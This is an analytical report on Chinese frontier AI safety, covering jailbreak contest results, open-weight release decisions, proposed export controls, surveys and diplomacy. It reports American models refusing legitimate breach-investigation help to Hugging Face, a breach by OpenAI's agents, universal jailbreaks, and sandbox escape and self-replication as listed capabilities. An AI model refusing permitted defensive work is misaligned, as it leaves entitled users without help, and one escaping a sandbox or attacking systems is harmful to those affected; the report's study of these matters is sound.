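In November 2026, Gray Swan, a company that organises public contests to break models' safeguards, ran one with 24 models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the easiest to break was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from the American chipmaker Nvidia, whose safeguards failed in 11.4 percent of attempts. The hardest was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 percent. This 38-fold gap between two American models is a good reason not to attribute weak safeguards to nationality, though it doesn't make Chinese models any safer.

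Closed American models can also have serious vulnerabilities. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Z.ai, though, these companies can fix every copy of their models after such a discovery.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It also says that, of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. Developers' priorities probably explain some of that difference, but the strongest safeguards may also need specialists and computing power that a Chinese start-up can't afford.

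### What safeguards cost in capability

The available results suggest that safeguards make a model worse mainly at particular kinds of work. If they made it worse at everything, a developer in a close race would have a strong reason to leave them out.

CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters for its capability tests because refusals would have lowered their scores. SaferAI's unfinished test of Claude Opus 4.7 is a more extreme case, since a customer who wanted that work done would have found the model useless for it and seen the safeguard as a shortcoming.

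How much business a developer loses through refusals depends heavily on who is asking. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to write an exploit, and 990 of them are defenders. A model that refuses everyone stops ten attackers but also turns away 990 legitimate users, who can go to a competitor, as the Hugging Face defenders did. A model that could distinguish the two groups would lose almost no users, but it has little evidence to distinguish them by when attackers and defenders make the same request.

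Scale AI's benchmark *Fortress* (2025) measures this trade-off. Experts wrote more than 1,010 prompts that seek dangerous help in areas such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, and paired each one with a harmless prompt. A model gets one score for the risk in its answers to the dangerous prompts and another for how often it refuses the harmless ones. A model that refused everything would do well on the first score but badly on the second. The filing standard applies the same idea to politics by limiting needless refusals.

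CAISI's capability tests also give some evidence on whether safety training makes a model worse at ordinary work. CAISI left the American models' trained refusals on throughout the tests, and those models still did better than GLM-5.2 at programming. On a test of translating software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78.0 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and GLM-5.2 scored 41.7. So a model with trained refusals can still be among the best. The refusals may still lower a model's performance, because the American labs have far more computing power and could make up for a loss that a Chinese start-up would notice. Measuring the effect properly would mean training the same model with and without the refusals and comparing the scores.

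## Decisions to release or withhold model weights

Publishing model weights is probably the biggest frontier safety decision a Chinese developer makes, because the developer can't take them back. It is also a commercial decision, since open models attract users. A company that withholds its weights for safety gives up users it wanted, so these decisions are better evidence of motive than a pledge.

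These decisions are weaker evidence about the government. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they can't have thought the risk unacceptable. But until October 2026 no rule clearly required officials to look at weights before publication, so some of those releases may reflect officials' inattention more than a judgement about risk.

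### Why developers and officials like open weights

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Then DeepSeek published R1, and Z.ai's leaders saw how famous a company could become by giving a model away. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, who runs product strategy at Z.ai, as saying that "you need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." Li also said a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because customers there wouldn't accept its API, a paid service that runs the model on the developer's computers. Customers who download the weights can run the model without sending any data to China.

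Fame also helps a start-up attract investors and engineers, as Webster points out. A company with few chips can let other firms run its model for users while it trains the next one. But those firms collect the revenue. Moonshot has started asking outside hosts for a share, and Alibaba has followed.

ByteDance, which already has hundreds of millions of users and its own cloud business, keeps its Doubao models closed. Releasing weights seems to most benefit companies that lack customers or hardware.

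Chinese officials have separate reasons to favor open weights. Domestic chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model they can inspect. Banks, ministries and the military can run it offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. According to the risk consultancy RANE, the US Commerce Department imposed such a cutoff in June 2026, when it blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within days of their release. Open models may also bring China influence abroad. Cheung and Wang cite the legal scholar Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries using Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them.

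A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for security, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with such a model, and the United States, which has it, already has better models. This is a reasonable argument about China's national security, but a criminal attacking one company needs far less hardware than a firm serving millions of users, and can rent it. The argument also omits foreign victims, such as a hospital in Brazil.

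### Alibaba closes a model, then reopens

Early in 2026 Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial. Alibaba has enough infrastructure to serve many users itself, and a customer who comes for the model may buy other cloud services.

Reports from inside the company support him. Cheung and Wang relay Chinese press accounts from January 2026 in which Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of the cloud division's chief technology officer.

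With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top "Max" models and began seeking a revenue share from outside hosts. The company appears to have found another way to make money from the models. Safety does not appear in any of these accounts as a reason for withholding the weights or for releasing them again.

Keeping Qwen 3.6 closed still had a safety benefit, since Alibaba could filter requests and ban users. But the decision is weak evidence of caution, because the same reasoning would make the release of Qwen 3.8's weights evidence of recklessness, and Alibaba's attitude to risk may not have changed between the two.

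### Kimi K3 and the July releases

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to The Wire China (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, and within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

Four days before Moonshot released K3's weights, the British and American testing institutes reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot didn't have time to retrain such a large model, but it could have postponed the upload. The same report also found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking, which could have reassured Moonshot.

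The curbs on offensive cyber use came later, and Concordia AI reported them in late October. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Chinese AI firms more generally were scaling back cyber capabilities amid the proposed export ban. Moonshot can apply such curbs to its own service and to future models, but not to the copies of K3 that people downloaded in July. Its service might now refuse a security researcher help that a criminal with the weights can still get. Adding the curbs before releasing the weights would have protected the public much better.

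### Hugging Face turns to GLM-5.2

In July, Hugging Face was investigating the breach by OpenAI's agents. Guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

The refusals are easy to understand because an attacker might ask for the same help as a defender. To investigate a break-in, a defender may need a model to read malicious code, explain how it works and predict what the attacker could do next.

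In this case, safeguards clearly led a user to choose a competitor. Hugging Face could not use the stronger American models for urgent, legitimate work, so it used Z.ai's model instead, which also brought Z.ai excellent publicity.

This is only one case, and Hugging Face is an unusual customer because it has the staff to run an open model itself, which many companies lack. It would also have had reason to keep the logs of a breach on its own machines.

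The downside came from refusing everyone. A developer can also prevent misuse by checking who its users are and giving known defenders a less restricted model. This takes staff time and somewhat delays new customers, but the developer loses fewer of them. Z.ai tried a version of this itself a few weeks later.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week review

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. The company said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks, while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Concordia AI reported in September that customers used GLM-5.3 online before the weights came out.

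The review let partners use the model's hacking capabilities while everyone else waited for the weights. It isn't known whether the review also made the published model safer, but someone could test this by giving the same exploit tasks to the August service and to the downloaded weights. Z.ai conceded that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model after release.

A two-week head start has some value for defenders. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 of high or critical severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But two weeks is short compared with the 90 or so days that security researchers commonly give a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish it.

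The delay also did little to hurt Z.ai's competitive position. Moonshot had waited 11 days between launching K3 and publishing its weights, so Z.ai's two weeks may have added only a few days to what a Chinese lab would do anyway, which is very little compared with an American lead of seven months or more. During the delay, customers could run the model only through Z.ai, and publicly describing a model as dangerously capable is also an effective way to advertise it.

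Even so, Z.ai said publicly that a model's abilities justified a delay, which goes further than its published safety policies do. The harm it was trying to prevent would fall mostly on strangers, so the GLM-5.3 delay is some evidence that Z.ai will make a small sacrifice for other people's safety. Only a much longer delay, or a decision never to release the weights, would show that it would make a large one.

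### From closed meetings to export controls

By early July, officials and developers were discussing limits on the most advanced models. Cheung and Wang, citing Reuters, say the commerce ministry had convened Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to RANE's summary of the same report, the talks covered export restrictions or licences for both closed and open models, and limits on funding for AI start-ups. Officials also raised the possibility of making the theft or leak of Chinese AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. That offence would address the loss of technology, and neither summary mentions a model causing harm.

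On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six of the AI technologies that companies would be barred from exporting and 17 that would need a licence.

The table groups the main AI entries, mostly as listed in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The last column is a judgement about what each entry mainly protects.

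| Technology | Proposed treatment | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code, changes it to avoid detection and can attack critical systems | Banned | Limit misuse |
| Models trained on China's "core data", whose leak would gravely harm the state or economy | Banned | Protect state data |
| High-performance agents used in defence, core government or critical infrastructure | Banned | Protect state systems |
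| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Licence | Both misuse and technology |
| Weights, source code and designs of the leading large models | Licence | Protect technology |
| Designs for AI chips and for clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors | Licence | Protect technology |
| Voice recognition, and translation of Chinese and minority languages | Licence | Protect state security |

Colville adds that the ban on attack tools also covers self-replication and escaping from a sandbox (an isolated test environment). This is the part of the draft closest to frontier safety.

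The commerce ministry's spokesperson gives safety as the first reason for the AI entries in the ministry's questions and answers on the announcement. The spokesperson says attack tools could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, and that non-state actors could use them to harm both national security and humanity's common security. The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control. But Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describe the catalogue as a way to prevent core technologies from leaving the country.

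### Do the controls protect technology or prevent harm?

The draft does both, but the entry most relevant to open weights seems mainly intended to protect technology. It would require a licence for a large model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) assesses which models would meet these criteria.

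No released Chinese model meets the computing test yet. The largest training runs behind these models used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models meet the size test, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. No Z.ai model does, including GLM-5.3, which Z.ai thought dangerous enough to delay. GLM-5.3 would need a licence only if it made a top-ten list or met the separate test for finding vulnerabilities.

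Under the top-ten test, a developer could need a licence because its model ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, skill at particular tasks, usage, training efficiency or safety. Licensing a model because it is among the safest makes sense if officials want to keep hold of whatever China does best, but not as a way of preventing harm.

The ministry also promises automatic licences for open-sourcing technology in the restricted category, so protecting technology can't be its only aim either. Publishing weights makes them available to anyone, including every foreign rival. If officials mainly wanted to keep frontier models at home, they would stop open release first, and they would have the same reason to stop it if they mainly feared misuse.

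Officials most likely wanted to keep the benefits of open models while gaining the ability to monitor and, if necessary, intervene. In Colville's reading of the draft, monitoring seems to be the priority for now, but the ministries have acquired a means of delaying or blocking releases later. The controls also protect things that developers don't usually publish, such as training code, and would make it harder for foreign companies to buy Chinese start-ups. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore, but Chinese authorities forced the deal to be undone. ChinaTalk writes that similar deals would need an export licence under the new catalogue.

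Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an API or an app without a licence, because the weights would stay with the provider. The company would keep its technology and could also choose to refuse dangerous requests.

The biomedical part of the same announcement would ban exports of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to give them new functions. None of the AI entries listed by Akin, however, covers a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Officials evidently consider the laboratory techniques dangerous but haven't applied the same reasoning to models that could explain how to use them.

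The controls also cover only exports. Unless another law prohibited it, someone in China could still use an attack tool that companies were not allowed to send abroad. This gives some support to Rebecca Arcesati's suspicion in the summer that Beijing was more worried about losing technology than about dangerous models. But a ban on exporting attack tools would protect people in other countries, whatever Beijing's motive.

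### How the controls work so far

The catalogue was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But since 16 October companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions.

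Registration has been quick for at least two developers, taking six days at most. According to a state media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, along with the procedures for open-sourcing models and authorising their use abroad. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed it had registered some recent and upcoming models. Other developers may wait longer, because the government had good reason to hurry two famous companies through and publicise it.

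The form asks for details such as the recipient, the end use and the level of secrecy. Officials can learn from these where a technology is going, but not whether a model will help someone break into a bank. A licence could become a safety check if the ministry also asked for test results. This might take little time. Colville notes that China's automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, about as long as Z.ai's review.

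Developers appear to have had some influence on the draft. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* relays a state media post in which two lawyers, comparing the draft with a version from a few months earlier, say it reflects several of the companies' concerns. The post was meant to reassure the industry, but the claim is believable because companies also won concessions on the chatbot rules in 2023.

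The rules may already have reduced the time some developers spend on safety testing. The controls don't cover technology that is already public, so a developer with a nearly finished model has a reason to publish before the catalogue takes effect, as ChinaTalk points out.

### Proposals for tiers

Several Chinese legal scholars want the rules on publishing model weights to depend on how sensitive the model is. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Basic, general-purpose technology would require only a filing. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology vital to national security would normally stay closed, or be opened only within strict limits.

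The October draft has a similar structure. Most models remain free to export, the leading ones need a licence, and a few technologies cannot be exported at all. The main difference is in the middle tier, where Chen wanted a security assessment but the ministry would approve open-source releases automatically. The draft is therefore much easier on developers than Chen's plan.

Huang Li, another scholar cited by Cheung and Wang, would go further than Chen and create a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find system vulnerabilities. This is closer to a real frontier safety rule because it depends on what a model can do, regardless of its size or rank. Taken literally, though, it would prohibit publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 and probably most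 good coding models, because they can find vulnerabilities, an ability that defenders also want. A workable version would need a threshold for how much help a model can give before its weights must be withheld.

Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on tiers of some kind. It is harder to tell whether officials will sort models by how dangerous they are or by how valuable they are to China. The two often go together, but they don't for GLM-5.3.

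### Why Beijing hasn't stopped open releases

In August, before the export controls, Webster considered three kinds of risk that might lead Beijing to stop open releases, and one advantage that may let it wait.

People often raise the risk that dissidents could use an uncensored model to organise against the Party. Webster doubts this worries officials much. They already check identities and monitor the platforms where people would have to organise, and running the best models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars.

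Webster thinks cyberattacks could change Chinese officials' minds, though an impressive benchmark score may not be enough to do so. China is already vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, so a new open model adds much danger only if some attacker has the skill, computing power and desire to attack China but has lacked a good enough model. He also thinks Beijing could suffer if people blamed a Chinese model for a catastrophe abroad. The recriminations could resemble those over Covid, which would give Chinese officials a selfish reason to prevent harm to foreigners.

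Webster expects that a convincing demonstration of biological or chemical weapons risk could prompt new controls, but not necessarily a ban on open weights. Officials might instead require developers to remove dangerous material from training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests. Removing the material is the better remedy for open models, because users who can retrain a model can undo its refusals more easily than they can add the missing knowledge.

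Webster sees an advantage in China's position as a follower. Chinese experts have told him that if AI produces an unexpected danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first, which would give Beijing time to block a release or require a specific fix. Some of what happened in 2026 fits this account. After the Hugging Face attack, Chinese officials added sandbox escape to both the safety framework and the export controls but did not stop open releases.

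The follower's advantage has two weaknesses. The first is that it works only for accidents that happen before the follower releases its own model. Suppose a Chinese lab publishes the weights of a model six months after the release of an equally capable American one, and the American model causes a disaster two months later. The Chinese weights will already be public, and nobody can recall them.

The other weakness is that American labs mostly keep their best models closed. An accident with a closed model can reveal a dangerous capability, but not what happens when thousands of strangers can use it without filters. China leads in releasing open weights near the frontier, so the first serious accident caused by such weights may well involve a Chinese model.

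Webster reports an opposing forecast from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks a major incident could very well lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases, even if smaller models stayed open. Both believe officials would act at some level of risk, but they disagree about whether officials would ban the top releases or ask for fixes and let them continue.

Whether Beijing tightened its rules after an incident would probably depend heavily on who was harmed. Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Beijing is unlikely to tighten its rules over that attack, but would be much more likely to do so after one that shut down hospitals in Shanghai.

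The table extrapolates from each argument to events that haven't happened yet. The third row shows what one would expect if the controls are mainly meant to retain technology.

| Reading | If nothing goes badly wrong | After a major accident at an American lab | After a major attack using a Chinese open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster: benefits still outweigh risks | Quick licences, continued open releases | Specific fixes required, then releases continue | Limits only if fixes seem inadequate |
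| Nguyen: an incident could force limits | Continued open releases | The most advanced releases may stop | The most advanced releases probably stop |
| Technology protection | Slower licences as Chinese models catch up | Little change | Little change, unless the victims are Chinese |

Companies may also withhold the weights of their best models before officials act. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Few outsiders could run a model that large, so releasing its weights would attract fewer users than releasing those of a small model. If Alibaba withholds the weights, hardware costs will explain the decision at least as well as caution or the export rules.

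## What surveys and interviews find

Outsiders can only guess why Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights or why Alibaba closed one model and opened the next. No known survey has asked Chinese developers whether safety puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Researchers have instead surveyed scientists, students and the general public, mostly about frontier AI safety or AI in general.

### Researchers and students

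Yi Zeng, one of the experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index, helped run two of the three most relevant surveys in China. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 responses from May to July 2021, before ChatGPT. About 29 percent of the respondents worked in AI research or development. "Strong AI" meant AI that matches or surpasses people in everything they can do. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023) reports 566 responses that Zeng and colleagues collected in the week after an open letter asked AI labs to stop training larger models. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) covers 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, questioned in April 2024.

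| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun, 2021 | Does strong AI pose existential risks to humans? | 68.4% yes |
| | Should strong AI be developed? | 77.1% yes |
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023 | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months? | 27.4% yes, 5.7% would pause all large models, 30.6% no, 29.5% thought a pause wouldn't work |
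| | Make an ethics, safety and governance framework mandatory for every large model used in social services? | 90.8% yes |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months? | 35.2% for, 43.3% against |
| | How worried are you that AI could eventually threaten the human race? | 17.3% worried, 63.7% not |
| | Should the Chinese government regulate AI? | 85.3% yes, 6.0% no |
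| | Will AI be developed safely without US-China cooperation? | 25.7% yes, 60.7% no |

Zeng and Sun asked about a hypothetical AI that may be superhuman, while Corvino and Li asked how worried people were about AI in general. Someone could easily answer yes to the first question and "not very" to the second, so the results don't show that fear of AI collapsed between 2021 and 2024. Zeng and Sun also shared their questionnaire with contacts on WeChat, and people who know AI ethics researchers have probably heard more about the dangers than most people.

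The 2021 answers also show that people's concern about a risk is a poor guide to whether they want to avoid it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent of respondents thought that strong AI endangers humanity and that people should still build it.

Zeng's 2023 survey comes closest to a survey of developers because it gives separate results for people who work on large models. Of these, 45.7 percent opposed the pause and 81.4 percent supported a mandatory framework. The write-up doesn't give the size of this group, but both percentages fit a group of 70, so they may represent 32 and 57 people.

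A pause above GPT-4's level would have held back OpenAI before any Chinese lab, so a Chinese developer who thought only about the race should have welcomed it. Survey participants who opposed the pause mostly said that large models do more good than harm, that stopping is impossible, or that development and governance should go together. Competition between countries hardly appears among the listed reasons; the write-up attributes one such comment to 0.15 percent of participants, which would be less than one person.

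The strong support for a mandatory framework fits the prediction that developers accept rules that bind all their domestic competitors. But the question included no drawbacks of regulation, and the survey closed a week before the CAC published its draft rules for chatbots, so respondents approved of regulation before they knew what it would require.

International surveys contain few people in China. For the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave a median 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction, compared with 5 percent for those who had studied in North America or Europe. This difference doesn't establish that concern is greater in China, because Asia includes many other countries and some of these researchers now work elsewhere.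 The difference also disappears in another question, which asked researchers to divide 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in every regional group.

People in industry were 61 percent as likely as the average researcher to take part. Survey samples can include even fewer Chinese residents. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) draws on a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers, of whom 21 lived in China.

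The choice of sample can reverse a survey's result. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers who had studied in China expected human-level AI in 28 years, while those who had studied in the United States expected it in 76. But Zeng and Sun, who recruited inside China, found that their participants expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts did. This may be because researchers who publish at international conferences differ from the people Zeng and Sun reached.

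### The public

Public opinion matters here because Chinese regulators seem to be strictest about failures that could anger the Chinese public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) provides the best recent evidence, from a December 2025 survey of seven countries that included 2,036 people in China. Participants repeatedly chose between two hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, which varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. This method makes people choose between things they might otherwise say they want.

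Across the seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety instead of innovation. Chinese respondents also favored safety, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), so the preference may be small or absent. They did prefer government rules to company rules and national regulation to international regulation. China was among the countries with the most support for regulating AI at all.

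Someone can want national rules and still see safety as a shared interest, since countries can learn from each other's accidents without a common regulator. The students who doubted that AI would be safe without American cooperation may have held this view. But the survey question didn't distinguish them from students who doubted that AI would be safe even with that cooperation.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI at work, in policing and in war, so their results are weak evidence about whether people would accept slower chatbots to prevent a cyberattack. They found that people with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs favored safety less strongly. They reported this for all seven countries together, but if it holds in China, developers may care less about safety than the public does.

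Simpler polls show great enthusiasm for AI in China. Corvino and Li cite a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 78 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Qian, in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, cites figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index of more than 85 percent for China and less than 45 percent for the United States.

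People can be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated. Among Corvino and Li's students, 80 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 85 percent wanted the government to regulate it. *Public Perception of AI* (2024) lists China among the countries most worried about losing jobs to AI and most eager to use it. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* warns against sweeping claims about Chinese enthusiasm, citing a survey in which only 17 percent of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30 percent of Americans.

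### Chips, filing and content

Interviews and first-hand accounts can show industry's views more directly than these polls. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026) was written by a participant in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts. It reports that Chinese policymakers and people from industry mainly talked about American chip restrictions, filing, content compliance, humanlike chatbots and copyright, while the Americans mainly talked about catastrophic risks and loss of control.

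Worries about filing mostly concern content safety, so they are weak evidence of a person's attitude to frontier safety. Many developers may not have considered biological testing, in which case they cannot see it as a competitive disadvantage.

Some Chinese experts in these talks saw American safety proposals as a competitive tool. They argued that Washington seeks negotiations when its lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is large. Others asked why the United States didn't regulate its own labs first. They also worried that joint testing of models could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. These objections concern who sets the rules, and a person could hold all of them and still want Chinese labs to test for the same dangers.

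A Chinese professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and said, "They just want to use AI to make some money." The professor also said that people on the social network Weibo don't believe in the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in AI's abilities once AI systems improve themselves.

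If this is right, many Chinese developers are not racing toward superintelligence and would lose little by agreeing not to build it. But a company that only wants to make money can still publish a model that helps criminals. One professor's impression is also weak evidence, and Alibaba's superintelligence roadmap doesn't fit it.

Concern about a dangerous capability can also lead people to build it. In ChinaFile's June 2026 collection of expert comments, *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, one contributor writes that Anthropic's Mythos made people in China worry about cyber defence and want offensive tools of their own. The contributor names 360, a Chinese security company, as one of the firms trying to catch up in finding and exploiting software flaws.

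Staff from 360 also contributed to the World Internet Conference's report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, along with people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Ant Group. At least some people in Chinese industry were therefore engaging with frontier safety by then. The contributor list includes anyone who supplied content or comments, so it doesn't show that the contributors' employers agreed with the report.

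### Scientists from alarm to dismissal

Chinese scientists have said a lot in public about extreme AI risks. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements by experts and officials in both countries and finds concern in each about intelligence explosions and AI escaping human control. The collection shows that some prominent people in China are concerned, but not how common that concern is, because Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged such risks. One of their examples is the TC260 warning that officials later cut from the national standard.

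China and the United States can also agree about the dangers of AI without agreeing on how to address them. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), which compares documents from both countries, rates the overlap on most governance approaches as moderate or weak.

Yi Zeng is among the most alarmed. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he signed both the 2023 pause letter and a statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety. MIRI campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for Chinese allies. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself. His warning may matter more than most academics' because he has had the leadership's attention.

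Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, also signed the pause letter. But in 2025, according to Logogram, he argued that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. He has called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, although his academy hasn't produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his lab does a lot of safety work.

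Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University comes closest to saying that making AI safer makes it less capable. He believes that machines can't become truly intelligent while obeying people completely, because they need some freedom and initiative. In 2022 he dismissed the risk of people using AI to make weapons but was already worried about deepfake fraud. Zhang is chief scientist at a company that sells AI safeguards, which gives him a reason to emphasise the problems it can solve.

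Some respondents to Zeng's 2023 survey called worries about large models meaningless because they believed AI would never have abilities beyond human imagination. People with this view have little reason to write papers or give speeches about extreme risks, so collections of public statements will tend to miss them.

Chinese experts also have to avoid contradicting Party policy. Logogram argues that they still have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership hasn't settled on a position, which long included loss of control over AI. Most of the statements Logogram cites come from Chinese-language speeches and articles for domestic audiences, so they probably weren't meant to reassure foreigners, though some experts may have wanted to look farsighted.

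Survey respondents face similar pressure. The students Corvino and Li surveyed gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, and they gave answers the government would like to the two questions closest to its policy, on regulation and on cooperation with the United States. But regulation is also popular in American polls, so the students may well have meant what they said.

### A survey of developers

A better survey would question people who influence releases at several Chinese developers, including product managers as well as safety staff. It would ask them to choose between specific plans for releasing a new model, with details that vary at random:

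| Detail | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Delay for safety testing | None, two weeks, three months |
| Who else has to do the same tests | Nobody, all Chinese developers, all Chinese and American developers |
| Who a failure would harm | The company's customers, other people in China, people abroad |
| Penalty for skipping the tests | None, the regulator blocks the launch |

A survey could vary the penalty to help identify people who see safety only as a burden, and vary who is harmed to help identify those who see it as a private need. If many respondents are willing to wait only when American developers do the same tests, they see the race as an assurance game, in which each side will cooperate if it expects the other to. If they are willing to wait as long as all Chinese developers test, the main pressure comes from domestic competition.

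The introduction should also vary, with half of the participants reading about a race between China and the United States and the other half reading about the same models as products of a growing industry. There is no known experiment of this kind with Chinese respondents either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the strongest version of the race story is mainly a Western one. If so, describing AI as a race might have little effect on Chinese developers, or it might give them a new reason to cut corners on safety.

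Employees may not feel free to criticise their company or the government. One solution is to show half of them four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Preventing harm to foreigners isn't worth a delay." Participants say only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody knows which people they are. However, the estimate is very imprecise. With 100 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be 28 percentage points either way.

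American developers should answer the same questions, because Chinese staff who put speed first may be no different from staff in San Francisco. It would also help to ask how long the safety tests took for each company's most recent release, whether anyone proposed a delay, and who made the final decision. Employees might refuse to answer because of confidentiality, but those who did answer would be describing what their company gave up for safety rather than what they think it should give up.

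## What diplomacy has shown

Negotiations show what governments would give up for safety. A government gives up almost nothing by signing a general statement, but it gives a rival something useful if it promises to report accidents, let foreigners test a model or cap the size of a training run. China's AI talks with other countries deal mostly with frontier safety and military AI. The outcome depends as much on US choices as on China's, so a failed deal isn't necessarily evidence of China's attitude to safety.

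### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, at a summit hosted by Britain, China joined the United States, the European Union and more than 20 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that countries should work together on the risks. Signing showed that Chinese officials were willing to treat these risks as an international problem. Because the declaration imposed no obligations, it did not show that they would give anything up to reduce them.

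The first official talks on AI between China and the United States, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame this mismatch for the talks' drift into politics and trade.

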